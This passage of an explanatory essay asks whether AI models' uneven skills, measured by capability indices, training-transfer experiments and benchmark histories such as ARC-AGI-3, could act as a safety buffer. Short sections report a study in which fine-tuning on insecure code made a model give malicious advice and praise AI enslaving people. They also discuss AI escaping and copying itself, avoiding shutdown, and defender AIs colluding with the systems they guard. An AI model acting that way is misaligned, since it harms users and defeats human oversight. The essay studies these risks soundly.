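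A computer estimates C, D and α by searching for the values whose predictions come closest to the known scores. There were 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the table was empty. The zero point is arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

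The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to newer data, and by June 2026 it combined 41 benchmarks. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8 on the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 167, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model. The best score rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) links the faster progress to reasoning models, based on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics.

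One number predicts individual scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores. But some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Epoch AI found the same pattern in its second component and named it "Claudiness", meaning that a model is good at agent tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

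The buffer claim needs early warning, which the index might provide. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. When noise was moderate and the speedup applied to every model, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace hadn't changed. A three-month delay would be short compared with most response times, but the method detects changes in general progress, and models could lose a weakness that matters for safety without much change in an average of 41 benchmarks.

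### The choice of tests

A general factor describes only the tests chosen for the analysis. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions would be the same.

Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on less familiar material, using adapted versions of three psychological tests. The combined results correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks. One of the tests was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and fills in the missing piece. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average. That figure could easily be wrong because it comes from at most ten models, but it shows how a skill can be almost entirely separate from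 the general factor.

People and models also differed in which version of the puzzles they found harder. People in an earlier study got 81% of the image puzzles right, while nine people who tried a text version averaged about 44%. The models generally did better with text. For the other two tests, Haznitrama and colleagues compared which conditions people and models found difficult. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern about as closely as people matched one another. So models can share a general factor that differs from the human one, and a high score on it would not imply a human-like range of skills.

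Krakauer thinks models have begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released since September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, which can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would usually account for more than half the variance even if the scores were random. The older benchmarks had also become easy for the best models, so there was little real difference left to measure.

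Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the five-test results and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. When five tests have nearly equal weights, each model's remaining scores add up to almost zero, so the average correlation must be around −0.25 whatever the models are like. The negative average is therefore not evidence of trade-offs between skills.

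### Why a strong factor can hide a growing gap

Suppose three successive models get these scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Spatial tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Second | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| Third | 80% | 25% | 55 points |

The correlation between the two skills is exactly 1 and a single factor explains all the variance, yet the gap between them still grows by 20 points. Standardising turns both columns into −1, 0 and 1, which removes the information about the gap. A factor study can show whether the models that are better at one skill are also better at another, but not how far apart the two skills are.

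A weakness shared by every model is even harder to see. If all of them score zero on a test, their scores don't vary, so the test has no correlation with any other. It then drops out of the analysis, even though it may measure the weakness that the buffer claim depends on.

Measuring the level of each skill avoids this problem. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI.

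| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding and updating information in use) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage (learning and keeping new information) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling fluently without inventing) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
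| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero in four of the ten areas, while GPT-5, two and a half years later, scored zero in only one. This weakens the case for relying on such deficits as a safety buffer. But the scores also became more uneven. Their standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 3.1, because mathematics and writing reached the maximum while memory storage stayed at zero. The scores also understate the unevenness, because a model at the maximum gets no extra credit for being far better than an educated adult.

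The total can also hide an important weakness, since a model that scored zero on memory storage and perfectly on everything else would get 90%, even if its intended task depended on storage. But a zero on storage doesn't prove that a model would fail at a long project. Hendrycks and colleagues try to test the underlying ability itself, and an agent that keeps notes in a file may manage without that ability.

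*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a theoretical paper, suggests why unevenness can survive so much progress. It compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. The model is reliable near a pylon and unreliable in the middle of a long span. If the bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But somebody walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. If a larger model has twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones.

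In this example the relative unevenness is unchanged, but a person who could safely cross any span under 5 metres can now cross the whole bridge, so the deficit has gone. Gans assumes the pylons are placed at random. Developers can instead target the longest spans, which would make the profile smoother.

### A scale without fixed intervals

The index makes it tempting to say that AI progress has sped up by some exact factor, or that a gap has halved. Such statements need a scale on which one point always means the same amount of capability, as one degree always means the same difference in temperature. No such scale exists for AI. The intervals in the Epoch index come from the choice of the logistic formula, and someone can rewrite that formula without changing a single predicted score. Let c_m = e^(C_m) and d_b = e^(D_b). Then

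score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + (d_b / c_m)^α_b)

GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 score 1.60, 2.09 and 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' original scale, so the two steps are about equal. On the new scale they score about 5.0, 8.1 and 14.2, so the second step is nearly twice the first. We can't determine from the benchmark results which scale is right, because both predict them equally well. Similarly, nobody can show that the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is the same increase in intelligence as the step from 130 to 145.

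The choice of unit also affects how the gap changes. In the table of three imaginary models, the gap grew from 35 to 55 percentage points. Another reasonable unit is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the failure rate. In log-odds, the gap falls from 2.54 to 2.14 and then rises to 2.48, slightly less than at the start. The standard scores that Morris and colleagues use at least give every skill a common reference point in human performance, but one standard deviation of mathematical skill may still not equal one of spatial skill.

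The models rank in the same order on all of these scales. The third model is better at spatial tasks than the second, and if some harm requires a 20% success rate at them, the third model has reached that rate and the second has not. Assessing the deficit premise and estimating the closing time require only facts of this kind, which can come from a test of the particular skill but not from a general index or a measure of overall unevenness.

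### What holds the scores together

Part of the general factor comes from comparing very different models. A large recent model beats a small old one at nearly everything, so test scores will correlate strongly in a sample that contains both, even if the skills tested have little to do with each other. Epoch AI warns that differences in computing power and release date have this effect on its figures. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for model size. When his statistical model accounts for size separately, the dominant factor disappears.

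Krakauer removed the effect of release date by comparing each model's performance with what was expected for its date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still high. This result isn't conclusive, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and in how much their developers spent on them.

Even a factor that survived every correction would have two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

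Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also points that way, though they might spend the money even if skills carried over from one area to another.

A weakness that matters for safety could fade in a deep world while developers were working on something else, but in a contingent world it would last until somebody found it worth fixing. That might take years for an obscure laboratory skill and months for a fault that annoys paying customers. To find out which world we are in, researchers have to train a model on one skill and measure how its other skills change.

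## What training experiments show about transfer between skills

Training a chess program to superhuman strength used to give it no other abilities. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not play draughts. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a general learning method that mastered chess, shogi and Go by having a program play against itself. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network learned nothing about Go.

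If language models worked like this, the buffer claim would be much stronger, since each dangerous skill would appear only when somebody trained for it. But a language model has already learned from text about nearly everything before its developers train it in particular skills. Training it in mathematics changes weights it also uses to write code or answer medical questions, so the training could improve or damage those skills.

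### How the experiments work

Researchers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little or no further training. They train copies of it on different material, then test all the copies inside and outside the area of training. Because the copies start out identical, a difference on the outside tests must come from the training or from chance, and repeated runs can reduce the effect of chance. Correlations between benchmark scores can't show that training caused the difference.

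Many of these experiments also compare two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers from people or from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and learns from their scores.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tried both methods on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model with 11 billion weights that handles images as well as text. In one task, a card game, the model had to write an equation that used four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the outside test. In the other task, the model had to follow directions through city streets. It learned to give its moves as compass directions, but had to use "left" and "right" in the outside test.

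On the text version of the card game, success under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with fine-tuning. In the text version of the navigation task, the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with fine-tuning. Guessing would have scored far more than 1.3%, so the fine-tuned model presumably kept answering in compass directions, and it may still have been able to identify the correct turn. Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning still needed some fine-tuning first, to get the model to answer in a stable format.

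In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried a harder test of transfer than a new rule in a familiar card game. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-weight model from Alibaba, only on mathematics. One copy learned by imitating a larger model's correct solutions, and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the right final answer. The tests outside mathematics included science, coding, planning and medical questions ("other reasoning" in the table), as well as tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation.

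| Average score | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning copy on other reasoning, but its four scores there average 51.0.)

Fine-tuning on mathematics reduced the model's score on the tasks that need little reasoning by more than half, while reinforcement learning improved scores in all three groups. Huan and colleagues examined the models' internals to find out why, and found that fine-tuning had changed the internal representations and word predictions much more than reinforcement learning had. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly changed the predictions of words that express logical connections, such as "But" and "So", while fine-tuning also changed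 the predictions of many words unrelated to the task.

The paper measures transfer by comparing relative gains:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A relative gain is the rise in a score divided by the score before training. The reinforcement-learning copy has an index of 79.6 for other reasoning, but most of that comes from a single benchmark of planning problems, on which its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that benchmark, the index would be about 15. The fine-tuned copy improved by a similar amount on the same benchmark, to 68.6%, so the base model may just have been giving its answers in the wrong form. The rise in the reinforcement-learning copy's coding score, from 29.7% to 40.6%, is better evidence of transfer, because fine-tuning on the same mathematics made coding worse.

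### Skills that need their own training

Mathematics and code are closely related, and both make up a large part of the text that models learn from. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of domains in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights, each on 3,000 examples from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables, and "simulation", which means working out what a program does without running it.

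Performance in mathematics, code and science improved whichever domain the model was trained on. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the training included them, and the pattern was similar at both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reasoning training brought out those abilities, whereas the other skills had to be learned. They did not vary the base models' training data, so this remains a hypothesis.

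The difference was large on zebra puzzles, logic puzzles in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house, who owns which pet and so on. A 7-billion-weight model trained on all six domains, including puzzles of this kind, scored 39.4%. Three other models of the same size, which their developers had trained mainly on mathematics or science, scored 1% or less.

This result has mixed implications for the duration premise. Training on mathematics did not improve performance on zebra puzzles, which supports the view that a weakness can last while a model improves elsewhere. But performance improved a great deal once the puzzles were included in training. In a smaller comparison, copies trained on a mixture of all six domains generally did as well in each domain as the specialists, and sometimes better, so adding logic did not make them worse at mathematics. Logic puzzles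 therefore seem to fit Epoch AI's "contingent" explanation, in which developers have to work on each skill separately.

In mathematics and code, training in other domains also raised scores on easy benchmarks far more than on hard ones. Specialising could also weaken other skills. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model on only the harder mathematics problems, it scored 21.7% on a difficult competition, compared with 15.8% after training on the full range, but only 73.1% on an easy coding test, compared with 82.3%.

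### What the 2026 experiments add

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same six domains in models of only 1.7 and 3 billion weights and found a different pattern of transfer. Training on tables raised accuracy on simulation by 14.6 percentage points, although Cheng and colleagues had found that simulation gained little from other domains. Training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0 points, and mathematics was among the domains that helped the others least. The different base models may explain the disagreement. If so, transfer between domains has to be measured again for each new model.

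Yang and colleagues also use a simple piece of mathematics to predict transfer during training. When a model trains on domain A, the training procedure calculates a gradient g_A, a list that shows how the error on A would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves the weights a small distance η in the opposite direction. The effect on another domain B is approximately

change in error on B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

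where g_A · g_B means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Imagine a model with two weights and g_A = (1, 2). If g_B = (2, 1), the product is 4, so training on A also reduces the error on B. If g_B = (2, −1), the product is 0 and B stays as it was. If g_B = (−2, −1), the product is −4 and B gets worse.

Yang and colleagues tracked how closely the six domains' gradients aligned and gave more training time to domains whose steps also helped the others. This raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points compared with other ways of dividing the time, and added less than 1% to training time. The gain is small, but it shows that developers can aim for breadth directly instead of waiting for it to emerge.

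For the buffer claim, transfer from verifiable tasks to judgement tasks matters more than transfer from tables to simulation. A verifiable task has a result that a program can check quickly, and a judgement task doesn't. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, studied a mild version of this with reinforcement learning on models of 3 to 8 billion weights. Some copies trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Others trained on open-ended conversation, where the score came from a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. The main results for the 4-billion-weight model were:

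| | Mathematics | Coding | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| After training on mathematics | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| After training on conversation | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The conversation column gives the share of comparisons that the model's answers won, according to another AI model acting as judge.

Training on mathematics raised coding scores by 24 points, though the material contained almost no programming. It improved conversation much less than training on conversation did. More checkable data doesn't seem to close this gap, because a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields still won only 30.3% of the comparisons. However, training on conversation improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Yin and colleagues think the reward model may have been judging whether answers were correct,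 in which case the conversation training included some mathematical feedback.

So training on some verifiable skills improved others, while conversation, which is harder to verify, lagged until it had its own training signal. Conversation is still a fairly easy test of judgement. The experiment didn't test choosing a research direction or running a project, and the judge was a language model. But Andrej Karpathy describes the same pattern in commercial systems. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he thinks progress has been greatest in areas such as code, where an automatic check can supply the reward, and weaker in writing and consulting. The article also mentions rumours that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would extend this kind of training to every domain, though nothing concrete had come of them.

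The difference between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning has partly held up. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical claims. Its score on a test of school arithmetic rose from 83% to 88% after reinforcement learning but was 82% after fine-tuning alone. The base model already gave its answers in the right format, so better formatting can't explain the gain, although school arithmetic is not far from the mathematics the model trained on. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can match or beat reinforcement learning in some cases, and proposes filtering the training data to narrow the remaining difference, so the choice of examples may matter as much as the method.

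### The 15 puzzle

In a very small model, researchers can see how the choice of training examples leaves a gap in what the model learns. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained one to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He wrote each puzzle as a sentence, with sixteen symbols for the starting board, then the number of the tile that moves at each step, and a full stop once the tiles are in order. An ordinary algorithm solved a million random boards, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in the resulting sentences.

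After training, the model solved 99.9% of new random boards. In 2,996 out of 3,000 tests, it played exactly the moves the algorithm would have played. It can't have memorised the solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. Then Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from finished. The model made a few moves, then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in a similar way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

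Bhatia traces the failure to the training boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million of them will most likely include none. The model had seen the last move of the puzzle a million times, since every solution ends with one, but always at the end of a long sequence of moves. It had almost certainly never seen a nearly finished board as the starting position, and it could finish a puzzle only after playing it for a while.

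An evaluator who tried only the easiest boards would wrongly conclude that this model can't play at all. Adding some easy boards to the training data would presumably fix the problem. Bhatia's model was trained only by imitation, on a single puzzle, so it illustrates how unevenness can arise but doesn't measure anything in a large system.

### The sceptical case

In her essay on jagged intelligence, Mitchell argues that missing examples don't fully explain the problem. A language model learns by passively predicting text, while people look for information, act on the world and care what happens. She thinks any picture of the world a model builds this way is unlike ours, and that its odd failures are evidence of the difference. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and calling the problem fundamental.

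Some of Mitchell's evidence comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. Their size doesn't affect the total of 190, yet every model tested did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals. Mitchell also describes a 2018 neural network that was highly accurate at recognising malignant skin lesions. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often did. A system can get the right answers without using the skill a person would need, in which case it has no such skill to transfer to other tasks.

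Taken strictly, Mitchell's claim that one skill doesn't predict similar ones is hard to reconcile with experiments in which training on mathematics raised coding scores by 24 points. Several of her examples also involve systems that newer ones have replaced. Her narrower claim still holds, that transfer is uneven and nobody can yet predict where it will fail, and Yang and Cheng's conflicting maps support it. Mitchell doesn't present this as a reassuring conclusion, and it isn't one.

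### When behaviour spreads

Training can spread a tendency as well as a skill. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. In about 20% of its answers, it gave malicious advice, praised the idea of AI enslaving people or said something similar, which the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model had apparently picked up the bad intent implied by the first set of examples.

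The fine-tuned GPT-4o gained no new abilities and its weak skills stayed weak, so this result doesn't show the kind of transfer that matters for the gap. But it does count against the Brookings essay's claim that the damage from wrong goals stays within particular domains, because the training covered one narrow kind of programming and the damage appeared in conversations about other things.

### From small models to the largest

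Apart from GPT-4o, the language models in these experiments are open models with at most 32 billion weights. Researchers use them because they can download them, retrain them many times and control the training data. That control lets them attribute the change to the training. It is harder to say how far the results apply to frontier systems, the most capable ones at any given time.

Many of these experiments use Qwen models, which is a reason for caution. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning improved mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. The effect was often strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families. If almost any training improves a Qwen model's mathematics, a gain after training on logic puzzles isn't much evidence that logic helps. Yin's and Yang's groups each repeated their experiments on a small Llama model, which helps address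 this problem but doesn't show whether the results hold for larger models.

Training may add more to a larger model. Cheng and colleagues measured how often at least one of many attempts at a competition problem succeeded. With 64 attempts, the 7-billion-weight base model caught up with its trained version, so training may only have helped it find, in fewer attempts, answers it could already reach. The trained 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and frontier developers train on many more domains. None of these experiments involved a project lasting days.

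ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, gives indirect evidence about transfer in frontier models. It supplies no instructions, so players have to discover the rules by experimenting, which people can do. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports an analysis of 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what a single action did but failed to work out the aim of the game. They also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves following the wrong rules. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% under its standard conditions. The improvement could come from better transfer or from practice on many similar games, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing what OpenAI trained the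 model on.

### What would settle it

Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan discussed transfer in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from April 2025. They agreed that evidence about transfer could help decide between their views. Narayanan thought the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, because agents will have to learn many tasks inside real organisations, where data arrives slowly and mistakes are expensive. Cotra suspected that companies might avoid much of this by training agents on games, code and simulations. In her illustration, an AI lawyer that had first done ten million practice runs on video games might need 10,000 real examples instead of ten million.

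Narayanan said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would be evidence against his view. The most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill that developers had built entirely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. A personal assistant that booked flights and sent emails well enough for him to use it would also change his mind about the pace of progress. Cotra wanted to know how well cheap training carries over to making money, surviving without human help and avoiding being shut down. She also looked for signs that models could notice their own errors and learn from a few examples. She thought both abilities were still below human level. Once they reached it, she thought, AI might become reliable at many tasks without separate training for each, and its uneven abilities could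 even out suddenly.

The published experiments don't settle this. When mathematical training improves coding, the skill has transferred between two areas where data is easy to get and results are quick to check, and neither side doubted that this could happen. The lag in conversation fits Narayanan's expectations better, but holding a conversation is very different from running a wedding.

Narayanan disagreed with Cotra about transfer, but he did not rely on the gap for safety. He thought people should assume that every model will be able to escape and copy itself, partly as a precaution. If weak models spread first, defenders can improve their protections as the models get stronger. A protection that depends on models being unable to escape may fail suddenly, with no other protection in place. Cotra was less sure that defenders would keep up, because they would rely on their own AI systems,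 which might cooperate with the systems they were supposed to stop.

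## How long known weaknesses have lasted

Benchmark records show how long a weakness lasted, which is what the duration premise depends on, though not why it disappeared. If developers have to train every skill separately but each takes only a few months, the buffer offers little protection. If the weaknesses that matter for safety have barely changed in years, the premise can hold even with considerable transfer between skills in other areas.

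### Measuring a closing time

One way to measure closing time on a benchmark is to count from its launch to the day the best model reached a human reference score. This is usually longer than the C in the earlier inequality, because it includes any months before the weakness began to fade.

| Benchmark | Best scores | Human reference | Change of tasks or setup | Reference reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
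| GPQA (PhD-level questions) | about 50% in 2024, 93% in 2025 | 81.2% (experts) | None | By 2025 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | 3.0% in May 2025, 84.6% in February 2026, 90.4% in July 2026 | 60% (average person) | None | Within 11 months of launch |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games), standard setup | 0.37% in March 2026, 62.7% in September, 79% in November | 100% (second-best of ten players) | None | Not after almost eight months |
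| ARC-AGI-3, developer's settings | 99.9% in September 2026 | 100% (same players) | Model keeps its reasoning between moves | Very nearly, within six months of launch |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | about 5% in July 2025, 97.6% in September 2026 | None | 43 corrected problems replaced the original 50 | Close to the maximum after 14 months |
| ClockBench (reading clock faces) | 50.1% in the 2026 AI Index | 90.1% | None | No |
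| OSWorld 2.1 (using a computer), whole tasks | 53%, then 55% in November 2026 | None | Successor to OSWorld 2.0 | Undefined |

The ClockBench figures and the later GPQA figures come from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by R&D World, a trade publication.

The two scores in the table are hard to compare exactly because Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, has corrected the benchmark. It found errors in 42% of the problems across the full benchmark. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors, and every faulty problem caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a launch score of 5% would correspond to about 9% on sound problems, still far below GPT-6 Astra's 97.6%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported the 97.6% score.

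Humanity's Last Exam has no single human score to mark when the gap closes, because its 2,500 questions come from specialists in many fields and no one person is an expert in all of them. No model reached 10% when the exam launched in January 2025. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro that November.

### The ARC series

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first ARC test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. In the first two versions, the solver looks at a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version is the set of games without instructions that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which the foundation defines as the ability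 to learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently.

AI scores fell to almost zero with each new version of the benchmark. The first version lasted about five years, until a test version of OpenAI's o3 model came close to human scores in December 2024. The second lasted at most eleven months, and the third less than six months, if results using the developer's own settings count. People who think the gap is closing see each weakness disappearing faster than the last.

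Sceptics can point to GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored over 90% on the first two versions of the test but only 7.8% on the third, as Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post in his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. What the model had learned about grids was not enough for games that most people can work out. Alberto found the score scandalously low compared with people's, but also scandalously high compared with the 0.43% that GPT-5.5 had managed three months earlier. Extrapolating from the chart, he expected models to saturate the third version by the end of 2026.

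Part of both the collapse and the recovery comes from the scoring, which The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. The score on a level that the model completes is

level score = min(1, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the model takes and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A model that needs ten times as many actions gets 1% instead of 10%. A person who needs half as many again as the reference player gets only 44%, so a model that scores 62.7% may be ahead of the average person. Squaring also makes improvement look steeper. If a model completed every level with the same efficiency, it could go from 7.8% to 62.7% by cutting its actions from about 3.6 times the human number to about 1.3 times.

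The models scored below 1% overall at launch, and inefficient play can't explain scores that low. The organisers planned to stop models at five times the number of actions a human took, and a level finished exactly at that limit would still earn 4%. The models must therefore have failed to finish most of the test.

The technical setup around the model, called a harness, also made a large difference. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a run in which the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material when it ran out of room. With these changes, GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

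The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the overall score with these settings as 38.3%. OpenAI says the score tripled, but 38.3 is almost five times 7.8, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rejected harnesses built specifically for the benchmark. That distinction makes sense because, as The Decoder reported at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

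The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects, but not its full reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this harness and 99.9% with the developer's settings. The standard harness makes it easier to compare models, but the developer's settings may give a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize says that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, presumably with the developer's settings. These comparisons count actions and ignore computation. The best run on the standard harness cost about $26,000, so using as few actions as people is only part of learning as efficiently as they do.

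### Better reasoning or more practice?

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the official record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited better reasoning, because the model translated puzzles into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which the researchers had not seen before. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without using any from the test.

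Opus 5 gained far less over Claude Opus 4.8 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with two other leading models. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on the genre. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the poor result might be isolated, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower overall score. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. So the improvement seems partly general and partly specific to the genre, but nobody outside Anthropic can work out the proportions from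 two benchmarks.

The proportions matter less to the duration premise than they seem to. Even if models learned only this genre, they did so within a few months of developers having a target, and the next genre might take about as long. The premise would then depend on which weaknesses developers choose to work on, and a useful skill such as operating laboratory software is an obvious target.

ARC-AGI-3 also shows that closing time measured from launch can be very different from C. GPT-5.5, released after the launch, did only slightly better than earlier models, and Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%. If the first convincing sign was GPT-5.6's 7.8% in July, a score near the human reference followed about two months later with the developer's settings. On the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% in November, according to the newsletter thezvi, so closing the gap there has taken four months so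 far. The developer in the earlier example needed 18 months to detect a change and respond. A puzzle score requires no response, but if a dangerous skill improved along the same curve, someone testing twice a year could miss most of the rise.

### Clocks, car washes and computer screens

Many weaknesses have lasted longer. In the AI Index's figures, the best model read clock faces correctly about half the time, compared with 90.1% for people. A variant of Google's Gemini had already scored at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The clock score is evidence that the weakness lasted through several generations of models, but it predates Opus 5 and Astra, so it doesn't establish that the newest models still have it.

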